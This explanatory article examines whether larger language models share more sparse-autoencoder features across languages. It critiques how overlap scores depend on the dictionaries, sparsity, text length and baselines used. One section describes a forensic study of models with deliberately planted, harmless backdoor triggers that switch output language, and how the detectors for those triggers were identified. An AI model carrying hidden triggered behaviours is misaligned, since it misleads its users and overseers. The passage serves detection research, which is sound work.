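# Do larger language models share more features across languages? Comparing models through separately trained dictionaries

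## Feature dictionaries and how sharing between languages is scored

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and most of them work in many languages. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, ask whether a model uses separate machinery for each language or the same machinery for several. One measurable version of this question is whether the English and Chinese versions of a sentence activate more of the same internal "features" in a larger model than in a smaller one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in 2025 that they do. If representations are shared, one analysis of a model would cover all its languages, while language-specific representations would require an analysis of each, as Bogdanov and Huang (2026) point out in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse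 Autoencoders*.

Researchers cannot count a model's features directly, so they train a second network to learn them, and they train a new one for each model they study. Any score for sharing between languages therefore depends on both the model and the second network, and the second network causes most of the difficulty in comparing a small model with a large one.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, counted about 1.2 tokens per word in English and 1.9 in Russian for Gemma-3-27B, an openly released Google model.

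The model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a layer as two steps. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream.

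The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. At a given layer and token position there is one activation vector, written $h$ below.

### The sparse autoencoder

The individual units of a network are hard to interpret, because a single one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large learned stock of them. It has an encoder and a decoder:

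$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $M$ rows and $d$ columns, where $M$ is much larger than $d$, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $M$ offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the resulting $M$ numbers to zero and outputs $a$, which has one non-negative entry per feature. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $M$ columns of length $d$, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is another offset, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction called a feature, and feature $i$ is active on a token when $a_i$ is above zero. The $M$ features make up the dictionary.

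Most current work uses one of two choices of $\sigma$. The first, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Every token then has the same number of active features, and training only has to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models at OpenAI.

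JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*,

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_0$$

where $z$ is the encoder's raw output for the feature, $H$ is a step function equal to one above zero and zero below it, $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each active feature. The threshold is there because an encoder often produces a small positive value for a feature whose concept is absent from the text. The older ReLU function removes only negative values and lets these false positives through. For anyone counting shared features this matters a good deal, since a false positive counts as much as a real activation.

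### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, while an SAE's features describe what the vector contains at one point in the model.

The ordinary transcoder covers a single layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) contrasts it with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features help to predict the MLP outputs of all later layers as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper for Anthropic's interpretability work of that year, define it by

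$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ carries their contribution from layer $\ell'$ to layer $\ell$. They trained CLTs of several sizes on two models, with 300,000 to 10 million features in total for a small 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

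### Width, L0 and reconstruction error

A dictionary's width is its number of features, $M$, and its expansion factor is that width divided by $d$, the length of the activation vector. When $d$ differs between models, fixing one changes the other. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives Qwen3-1.7B about 32,000 features per layer and Qwen3-8B about 64,000. The expansion factor is 16 for both because the larger model's vectors are twice as long. The Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* instead all have 163,840 features. Width can also overstate the number of usable features, since some stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million still fired.

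L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Researchers set it directly through $k$ in TopK, while in JumpReLU it depends on $\lambda$. Published values vary a lot. Karne chose SAEs with an L0 between 10 and 20, Bogdanov and Huang used TopK with $k = 128$, and Ameisen and colleagues reported an L0 of around a hundred for their CLTs.

Reconstruction error is the difference between the original activation and the dictionary's reconstruction of it, $h-\hat h$. Gao and colleagues report it as the mean squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues emphasize the trade-off between error and L0, since fewer active features usually mean a worse reconstruction at a fixed width and with a fixed training method. Gao and colleagues also found that, with $k$ held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries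 to reach the same error.

The loss can be substantial even in a very large dictionary. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The missing information may also bear directly on language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied activations from prompts that Gemma-3-4B translated well into prompts that it translated badly. Around layers 15 and 16, they found a signal that switches the output to English and acts like a single direction in the activations. No set of SAE features reproduced its effect, so counting active features will miss a signal of this kind.

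### Scoring a text and its translation

The procedure starts from parallel texts. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, took theirs from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences with translations into 200 languages, and Karne took 300 sentences from its successor, FLORES+. The researcher runs a sentence and its translation through the model separately, passes the activations at one layer through that layer's encoder, and writes down which features are on. For a text $s$ and layer $\ell$ this is the active set

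$$F_\ell(s) = \{\,i : a_i^{(\ell)}(s) > 0\,\}$$

A text has many tokens, so the scoring rule has to specify which ones count. Karne uses only the last token, because taking the maximum over all positions pushed every score close to 1. Anthropic counted a feature if it fired anywhere in the text. Scoring also ignores strength, so a feature that is barely on counts the same as one that is strongly on. This seems to be a minor problem in Karne's data. At a middle layer of Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within a tenth of theirs.

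Write $A$ for the active set of a text at one layer and $B$ for the active set of its translation at the same layer. Their overlap is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = \frac{\text{number of features active in both}}{\text{number of features active in either}}$$

The score runs from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets). The researcher averages it over all the texts at each layer, then repeats the calculation for pairs of texts in the same two languages that are not translations of each other. This second figure, the unrelated-text baseline, is needed because some features fire on nearly any text and two large sets will share members by chance.

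A toy dictionary of ten features shows the arithmetic. Several of the labels are real. Karne lists Gemma-3-27B features labelled "airport", "damage", "emergency preparedness", "musical instruments" and "mice", and Deng and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is strongly active on Chinese and hardly at all on nine other languages. The other labels and the pattern of activity are invented. The three texts are the English sentence "Rescue teams reached the airport after a flood damaged three planes", its Chinese translation, and an unrelated Chinese sentence about a student who plays the violin to three mice.

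| Feature | English sentence | Chinese translation | Unrelated Chinese sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport | on | on | |
| damage | on | on | |
| emergency preparedness | on | on | |
| end of a sentence | on | on | on |
| English text | on | | |
| English articles ("a", "the") | on | | |
| Chinese text | | on | on |
| Chinese measure words | | on | on |
| musical instruments | | | on |
| mice | | | on |

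The English sentence and its translation share four of the eight features active in either, so $J = 4/8 = 0.5$. The English sentence and the unrelated Chinese one share only one of the ten features active in either, the end-of-sentence feature, which gives a baseline of 0.1.

Comparing English sentences with reworded Russian translations, Karne found a mean overlap of 0.39 across the layers of Gemma-3-27B, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Unrelated Russian sentences, matched in length to within three words, gave a baseline of 0.13. English sentences and their own English paraphrases reached only 0.63, so a good part of the gap between 0.39 and 1 comes from wording rather than the change of language. Overlap between translations also rises as the samples get longer, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

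### The shared fraction

Some researchers report the share of a text's active features that are also active in the translation. In the toy example this is four out of six, or two thirds, for the same pair of sentences that scored 0.5 before. When both sets have $n$ members and $m$ of them are common, the shared fraction is $\varphi = m/n$ and the Jaccard index is $J = m/(2n-m)$, from which it follows that

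$$\varphi = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

Bogdanov and Huang compute this score by dividing the number of shared features by $K$, which they fix at 128. When the sets differ in size, each text has its own fraction, and the formula gives the average of the two, weighted by set size.

When the feature sets are equal in size, the two scores always rank pairs of texts in the same order, but they do not preserve ratios. Karne's scores of 0.39 for translations and 0.13 for the baseline convert to shared fractions of roughly 0.56 and 0.23, so translations score three times the baseline on one scale and about 2.4 times on the other. A claim that one model shares "twice as much" as another is therefore ambiguous unless the score is specified.

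### One dictionary for each model

Sharing between languages is scored within a single dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, trained separately for each model. Feature 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 500 in another. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore means scoring each within its own dictionary and then comparing the results, so a difference between the scores could come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

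The measured fraction of features shared between languages can change with how the SAE is trained, even when the model stays the same. Bogdanov and Huang trained two SAEs on the same activations at each layer they studied, with the same width and the same $K$. The first was trained only to reconstruct the activations. The second also had a training term that rewarded similar features for the same mathematics problem in different languages. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, the shared fraction was between 1% and 17% with the first SAE, depending on the layer, and between 9% and 39% with the second. More overlap did not reliably mean that the languages used the features in the same way. When Bogdanov and Huang swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured the disturbance to the model's next prediction, the second SAE did better at every layer tested in the Qwen models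 and at none of the 16 tested in Gemma-3-4B.

Karne found that using a dictionary of 262,000 features instead of about 16,000 on Gemma-3-27B lowered all the overlap scores but left the comparisons in the same order. This suggests that contrasts within one dictionary, such as translations versus unrelated texts, are much more robust than the absolute scores, which comparisons between models rely on.

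In the plain SAEs of Bogdanov and Huang, Gemma-3-4B shared 87–96% of its active features between languages, while Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of similar size, shared 4–6%. Both dictionaries had an expansion factor of 4 and a $K$ of 128. But the Gemma SAEs were trained on 1.95 million activation vectors and the Llama SAEs on 0.79 million, because Llama solved fewer of the problems in all six languages. The models may really differ that much, or the dictionaries may account for some of the gap. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

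## The finding that a larger model shares more, and what was compared

The claim that larger models share more features across languages comes mainly from one experiment, which Anthropic published in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared it with one smaller model. Haiku, released in October 2024, was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, so it is large only relative to that smaller model.

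### The experiment

Lindsey and colleagues began with Haiku alone. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features that contributed to each answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then checked that these features affected the output. When they suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a word like "little" or "tiny" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it answered "cold" in all three languages.

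A few short prompts cannot show how common such features are, so Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For every version of every paragraph, they recorded each feature that fired anywhere in the text. They then computed the overlap $J$ separately for each paragraph, layer and pair of languages. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. They did this for Haiku and for the smaller model, and plotted the scores against relative depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, so that models with different numbers of layers fit on one chart.

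Overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues connect this with an existing hypothesis that early layers assemble word pieces into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into word pieces, tasks that both depend on a particular language's vocabulary.

Haiku had more overlap between languages than the smaller model. The difference was larger for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet, than for English–French. Both models had their highest overlap between English and French.

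The Chinese pairs are probably the better test of shared meaning. English and French have many similar words, and a tokenizer can cut them into some of the same pieces. A feature that responds to one of those pieces will then fire on both texts even if the model represents their content differently. The unrelated-text baseline doesn't remove this effect, because two unrelated paragraphs rarely contain the same names or cognates. Chinese text shares far fewer of these pieces with its translation, apart from numerals and the occasional name in Latin letters.

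Lindsey and colleagues plot the scores as curves and give no values. The vertical axis of the chart in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is marked up to 0.3, so even in the middle of Haiku, most features active on a paragraph or its translation seem to have been active on only one of them. A $J$ of 0.3 corresponds to a shared fraction of about 0.46. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that paragraph length also affects these values, although both models read the same paragraphs.

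### From "the smaller model" to "model scale"

Anthropic described this result much more broadly in some places than in others. Where they report the measurements, Lindsey and colleagues write only that Haiku generalizes more than "the smaller model". They introduce the same material by writing that multilingual features "represent an increasing fraction of model representations with scale". In their closing discussion, they again compare Haiku with just "a smaller, less capable model", and suggest that general representations are linked to capability.

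Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), appeared on the same day and is the source of the best-known version of the finding. It states that shared circuitry "increases with model scale" and that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model. The news site The Decoder, in *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, then generalized from this one pair of models, reporting that larger models like Claude 3.5 overlap more than smaller ones.

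The figure of "more than twice" is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. Anthropic doesn't specify which layers or language pairs it used, although the gap depends on both. The ratio also depends on the choice of score. In an invented example, Haiku has an overlap of 0.30 and the smaller model 0.14, each with a baseline of 0.05. Haiku's overlap is then 2.1 times as high. Converting both overlaps to shared fractions lowers the ratio to 1.9, which is less than twice, while subtracting the baseline from both overlaps raises it to 2.8. All three ratios are reasonable summaries of the same data.

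The proportion of shared features counts only features active on a given text, which are a tiny part of the dictionary. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many of Haiku's features are multilingual overall.

The term "circuitry" is too strong for this experiment, which counted only active features. A circuit also includes the features' effects on one another. In the study of "small" and its opposite, 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of them mattered enough to remain in all three simplified circuit diagrams. By that comparison, counting active features overstates how much circuitry the languages share.

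The overlap score can also understate sharing. Lindsey and colleagues traced three further prompts in each language, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The shared features they picked out made up only 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in the circuit diagrams, yet 10–58% of the paths ran through them. A few shared features can therefore account for much of the computation, but the overlap score counts each of them the same as a feature with almost no effect. The multilingual case studies cover only Haiku, so they cannot show whether its shared circuits are more extensive than those of the smaller model.

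### The smaller model and the two dictionaries

The running text never names the smaller model, but the chart's legend labels the lower curve "Smaller 18L model". This is the 18-layer research model on which Ameisen and colleagues developed the method in the companion paper. Neither paper gives a parameter count for 18L or Haiku, so we don't know from them how much larger Haiku is.

It is less clear which dictionaries were compared. Lindsey and colleagues say they used the 30-million-feature dictionary for their work on Haiku, presumably including the overlap experiment. They don't say which 18L dictionary they used. The largest is the natural guess, because Ameisen and colleagues used it for many of their other evaluations. The table gives their figures for the largest dictionary of each model.

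| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens for the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text for the dictionary | pretraining text only | pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Sparsity penalty | the same at every dictionary size | higher for larger dictionaries |

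Haiku's dictionary had three times as many features as 18L's and 2.7 times as many active on an average token, but it still failed to reconstruct nearly twice as large a share of its model's MLP outputs. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models need wider dictionaries. Haiku's dictionary was also trained on more text relative to its size, about 530 tokens per feature compared with 300 for 18L's.

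For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty (the loss added for each active feature) fixed as they enlarged the dictionary, and the error fell while L0 stayed roughly the same. For Haiku, they found that L0 would rise with dictionary size unless they increased the penalty. When they increased it, both L0 and the error fell as the dictionary grew. They generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, because dictionaries in that range gave interpretable results in their tool for viewing circuits. This is a sensible way to choose a dictionary for studying one model, but it doesn't make the dictionaries of two models comparable.

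L0 is also less informative here because the published figures appear to count active features across all layers together, whereas the experiment scored overlap one layer at a time. The 18L dictionary covers 17 layers because the model's first layer has no MLP, so an L0 of 88 means an average of about five active features per token in each layer. The same average cannot be calculated for Haiku because Anthropic has not published its number of layers.

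Even the better-fitting dictionary leaves out a good deal. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of 18L with the output of its largest dictionary, the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. They had limited these to prompts where 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. If the parts of the two models that the dictionaries miss are more or less language-specific than the parts they recover, each model's overlap score will be off by an unknown amount.

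These differences could widen or narrow the gap. Judging by Karne's results for Gemma, a wider dictionary would lower Haiku's overlap, while having more features active would probably raise it.

The models differ in training and ability as well as size. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful conversation. 18L has only been pretrained. Haiku, a finished product, has also been fine-tuned, so Ameisen and colleagues included fine-tuning text when they trained its dictionary. The models differ in ability even on simple tasks. When Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, they put "calc:" before each sum because 18L did much better with it, though Haiku did not need the prefix.

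### Trigger detectors in a 1B and an 8B model

A second claim that sharing grows with scale comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a suite of English-French models whose developers had planted two harmless backdoors. One three-word, Latin-sounding phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. They looked for features that detect each phrase and asked whether the same features detect both.

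They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is high only if the feature fires on nearly all the prompts with the phrase and on almost nothing else. A feature counted as shared if it scored at least 0.8 for both the French phrase and the German one. None of the 10 eligible layers in the 1-billion-parameter model had a shared feature. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had at least one, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.370.

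The two models' dictionaries are much more alike than those in Anthropic's comparison. Antoun and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer's residual stream, using JumpReLU and a target of one active feature per token for both models. They trained each dictionary on 4 billion tokens of text. The main remaining difference is width, with about 65,000 features per layer for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger one.

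However, Anthropic measured a different kind of sharing. The two phrases are not translations of each other, and both come at the end of English prompts. A feature that fires on both might respond to odd Latin words or to an upcoming change of language. Neither response would show that the model represents the same content the same way in French and German.

The sets of detectors are also very small. Even with a much looser F1 threshold of 0.05, Antoun and colleagues list only 50 features for the French phrase across 15 layers of the small model and 80 across 31 layers of the large one, or about three per layer. If each phrase had two detectors at some layer and they shared one, the Jaccard index at that layer would already be 1/3. The 0.370 may therefore depend on single features at some layers, and it isn't comparable to an overlap between paragraphs with hundreds of active features.

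Antoun and colleagues also tried a 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model but could not reliably train dictionaries for it. Their comparison therefore covers two model sizes, as Anthropic's does.

### Three ways to read the claim

"Larger models share more" can mean that Haiku shares more than 18L, that larger models in general share more than smaller ones, or that making a model larger causes it to share more. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

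The comparison between Haiku and 18L is the closest to the data, but concluding that the models themselves differ still means assuming that the dictionaries did not produce the gap. The pattern across languages gives this assumption some support. The gap was wide for the Chinese pairs and narrower for English and French, and a dictionary that inflated all of Haiku's scores by the same factor would not produce that pattern. Other causes could produce it, however. If 18L or its dictionary had seen little Chinese text, for example, 18L's scores would drop most on the Chinese pairs, and Anthropic has not published the mix of languages used to train either one. It seems likely that Haiku does share more than 18L, though the figure of "more than twice" could easily be wrong as a statement about the models.

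The claim that larger models share more features across languages needs evidence from more than one pair of models. If size had no bearing on sharing and the scores were in random order, the larger of two models would still score higher half the time. With $n$ models of different sizes, the chance that scores rise with every increase in size would be $1/n!$, which is 1 in 6 for three models and 1 in 120 for five. Anthropic's comparison and the Gaperon one each have $n = 2$, and combining them would probably overstate the evidence because they measure different things.

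Bogdanov and Huang's scores for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are similar in size, differed by more than a factor of ten. Differences unrelated to size can evidently be far larger than a factor of two, so a large gap between a larger and a smaller model may be no stronger evidence than the order of their scores alone.

The data give even less support to the claim that greater size causes a model to share more features across languages. Testing that claim requires models that differ in size and in as little else as possible, but the two that Anthropic compared, Haiku and 18L, also differ at least in fine-tuning and general ability. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shared representations go with capability, which is compatible with size having no direct effect. More or better training data can make a model more capable without changing its size, and the model might share more features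 across languages as a result. Comparing Haiku with 18L cannot separate these explanations, because Haiku is both larger and more capable.

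## How the overlap score changes with text length, sparsity and chance

Two models can get different overlap scores even if they share features across languages to the same extent, because the score also depends on how many features each dictionary activates, how many of those activate on nearly any text, and how much text the researcher uses. We can roughly estimate the effect of each factor with simple arithmetic.

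### Overlap by chance

Suppose a dictionary has $W$ features and every text switches on $m$ of them at random. A given feature is then on in both of two texts with probability $(m/W)^2$, so the texts share $m^2/W$ features on average. Dividing by the size of the union gives the chance overlap:

$$\mathbb{E}[J] \approx \frac{m^2/W}{2m - m^2/W} = \frac{m}{2W-m}$$

Ecologists use the same index to measure how often two species live in the same places. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that two species that occur independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ have an expected index of $p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2-p_1p_2)$. Setting both probabilities to $m/W$ gives the formula above.

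If a dictionary has 10,000 features and 500 are active on each text, the chance overlap is 0.026. With 1,500 active it is 0.081, so tripling the number of active features roughly triples the score of a model that shares no features across languages. Purely random overlap is negligible in Anthropic's dictionaries, however. The largest one for 18L has about 590,000 features per layer if the layers have equal numbers, so even with 500 active on a paragraph, the formula gives only 0.0004.

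Real baselines are far higher than the formula predicts. Karne found an average of 22 active features per text at a middle layer of Gemma-3-27B, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. For unrelated sentences, the formula predicts an overlap of 0.0007, but the measured baseline was 0.13, nearly 200 times as high. Two sentences with 22 active features each would share about five at that overlap.

Most of these five are probably features that fire on almost any text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Many track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or document, and others track parts of speech or the first letter of the next word. To check whether dictionary training had created these features, they removed the features' directions from the model's activations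 and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no features that were active this often. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the frequent features seem to reflect something in the model itself.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several features that are active on over 90% of tokens, and others that fire on the special token marking the beginning of a text. If a researcher counts features that fire anywhere in a text and doesn't exclude that token, the features that fire on it will be active in every text.

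A few always-on features raise the baseline a lot. In the dictionary of 10,000 features with 500 active, making 50 of the 500 always-on raises the expected overlap of unrelated texts from 0.026 to 0.076. A model may well use the same position-tracking features in English and Chinese. This is sharing between languages in a sense, but it doesn't show that the model represents a sentence's meaning the same way in both.

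### More active features

Haiku's dictionary had an average L0 of 235 and 18L's had 88. The effect of extra active features on the overlap depends on which features they are. If a text and its translation share $I$ features and have $U$ in their union, and the extra features add $I'$ to the first number and $U'$ to the second, the new score is

$$J_{\text{new}} = \frac{I+I'}{U+U'}$$

The new score is an average of the old score and the extra features' overlap $I'/U'$, weighted by $U$ and $U'$. The score rises if the extra features overlap more than the existing ones and falls if they overlap less.

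For example, if two texts have 500 active features each and share 300 of them, their overlap is 300/700, or 0.43. If a less sparse dictionary adds 500 language-specific features to each text, the overlap falls to 300/1,700, or 0.18. If it adds the same 500 features to both texts, the overlap rises to 800/1,200, or 0.67. The model is the same in all three cases. Anthropic has not published enough to tell which case is closer to Haiku's.

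A dictionary can also have too few active features. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric argument to prove that if a dictionary allows fewer active features than the number of independent ways the activations vary locally, some nearly identical activations must get different sets of active features. A model could then represent a sentence and its translation almost identically and still get a low overlap score.

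The overlap score $J$ cannot reach 1 when the two sets of active features differ in size. If the English version of a paragraph has 500 active features and the Chinese version has 1,000, $J$ cannot exceed 0.5, even when every English feature is also active in Chinese. Counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the text can easily make the sets unequal, because one version may have many more tokens than the other.

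### Correcting for the baseline

Researchers can report the raw overlap $J$, convert it to the shared fraction, or adjust it for the baseline $B$ of unrelated texts. When the active sets are equal in size, the conversion preserves the order of two scores but changes their ratio. If $J$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the shared fraction rises only from 0.33 to 0.57, and $J$ would have to reach 0.5 for the shared fraction to double. The difference is smaller at low scores. For example, halving the shared fraction from its value at $J = 0.30$ brings $J$ down to 0.13, rather than 0.15.

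Correcting for the baseline can reverse the ranking of the models, since each model has a different baseline. The simplest correction is to subtract the baseline from the score, giving $J-B$. Chung and colleagues define a centred index this way, using the overlap expected by chance as the baseline. Another option is to divide the difference by its largest possible value, giving $(J-B)/(1-B)$, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for identical sets.

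This second correction has a particularly clear meaning when applied to the shared fraction. Suppose each text has $m$ active features, $c$ of them are always on, and unrelated texts share only those. If a text and its translation share $s$ features, the corrected fraction is

$$\frac{s/m - c/m}{1 - c/m} = \frac{s-c}{m-c}$$

which is exactly the shared fraction with the always-on features left out. Karne's figures for English and Russian, 0.56 for translations and 0.23 for the baseline, give a corrected fraction of about 0.43.

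The invented scores below show how the choice of correction can decide which model comes out ahead.

| | $J$ | $B$ | $J-B$ | $(J-B)/(1-B)$ | Corrected shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Larger model, case 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Larger model, case 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

In case 1 the larger model has the higher raw score, but the smaller model scores higher after any of the corrections. In case 2 the larger model scores higher on every measure except the simple difference. The simple difference is the least fair of these measures when baselines are far apart, because a model with a high baseline has less room to rise above it.

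In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) applied a similar correction to another claim about model size. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent the world more and more alike as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. The researchers retested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They repeatedly shuffled the texts to break the pairing and recomputed the similarity each time. They then corrected the real score much as in the fourth column of numbers, but instead of the average shuffled score they used a stricter threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed.

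The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares how two networks arrange the whole set of inputs. It stayed near 0.85 on a measure that compares only each input's nearest neighbours. The first measure's chance level grows with the length of the models' activation vectors, so bigger models score higher automatically. The second's chance level depends only on the number of inputs and the number of neighbours, which a researcher can keep the same for every model. The feature overlap score is closer to the first measure, since its chance level depends on properties of the dictionary that usually differ between models.

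Gröger and colleagues also showed that reporting only the best-matching layers favours deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. A comparison of peak overlap between an 18-layer model and a deeper one should therefore include each model's peak for unrelated texts, computed in the same way.

Ecologists have seen trends reverse for a related reason. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed plant records from 16 Italian islands. The Jaccard index and the paper's own index, $\alpha$, showed opposite trends in how much plant communities changed as the number of species on an island increased. For features, $\alpha$ is the logarithm of an odds ratio: the odds that a feature is on in the translation if it is on in the original, divided by the odds if it is off.

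Their index isn't a good way to compare dictionaries, though, because it depends on the number of features that are off in both texts, which a researcher can change at will. In the earlier example with 300 shared features out of 500 per text, a dictionary of 10,000 features gives an $\alpha$ of about 4.2. Adding 90,000 features that never fire raises it to 6.6. The formula for chance overlap has the same weakness, because dead features increase $W$. The unrelated-text baseline counts only features that fire, so dead features don't affect it.

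The shared fraction, corrected with a measured baseline, is probably the best of these options for comparing two models. But it doesn't correct for a dictionary that adds language-specific features to every text. Those features lower the overlap between translations, and this can't be detected from the baseline because unrelated texts in the same two languages don't share them either.

### Counting a feature that fires anywhere

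Lindsey and colleagues counted a feature if it fired on any token. This is a form of max pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across all the tokens. It makes the overlap score depend on how often features fire, even when they respond to the same content in both languages.

Suppose a set of features responds to a paragraph's topic, and each feature fires on any token with probability $q$ in both languages, independently of the other tokens. The chance that a feature fires at least once in $T$ tokens is $P = 1-(1-q)^T$, and the expected overlap of the set is $P/(2-P)$. The table gives this overlap for two firing rates and two text lengths.

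| Chance of firing on a token | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 4% | 0.39 | 0.97 |

The overlap ranges from 0.20 to 0.97 even though the languages share all of these features. Short texts give low scores because a feature often happens to fire in one version and not in the other. At 20 tokens, doubling the firing rate nearly doubles the overlap, so a dictionary with a higher L0 could produce a gap about as large as the one Anthropic reported without any difference in the model. At 100 tokens, the same change raises the score by only about a quarter.

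Real features do not fire independently on each token, but it is realistic to assume that they fire intermittently. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text.

With max pooling, Karne got scores near 1.0 even for unrelated texts, which suggests a more serious problem. Averaging over the tokens gave scores that varied erratically from layer to layer, and only using the last token cleanly separated translations from the baseline.

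This saturation is surprising for a dictionary of 16,384 features. Karne's sentences averaged 26 to 48 tokens, depending on language and script. Even if each of 48 tokens activated 22 different features, fewer than 1,100 would be active, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only 0.03. Unrelated sentences can score near 1.0 only if they activate nearly all the same features.

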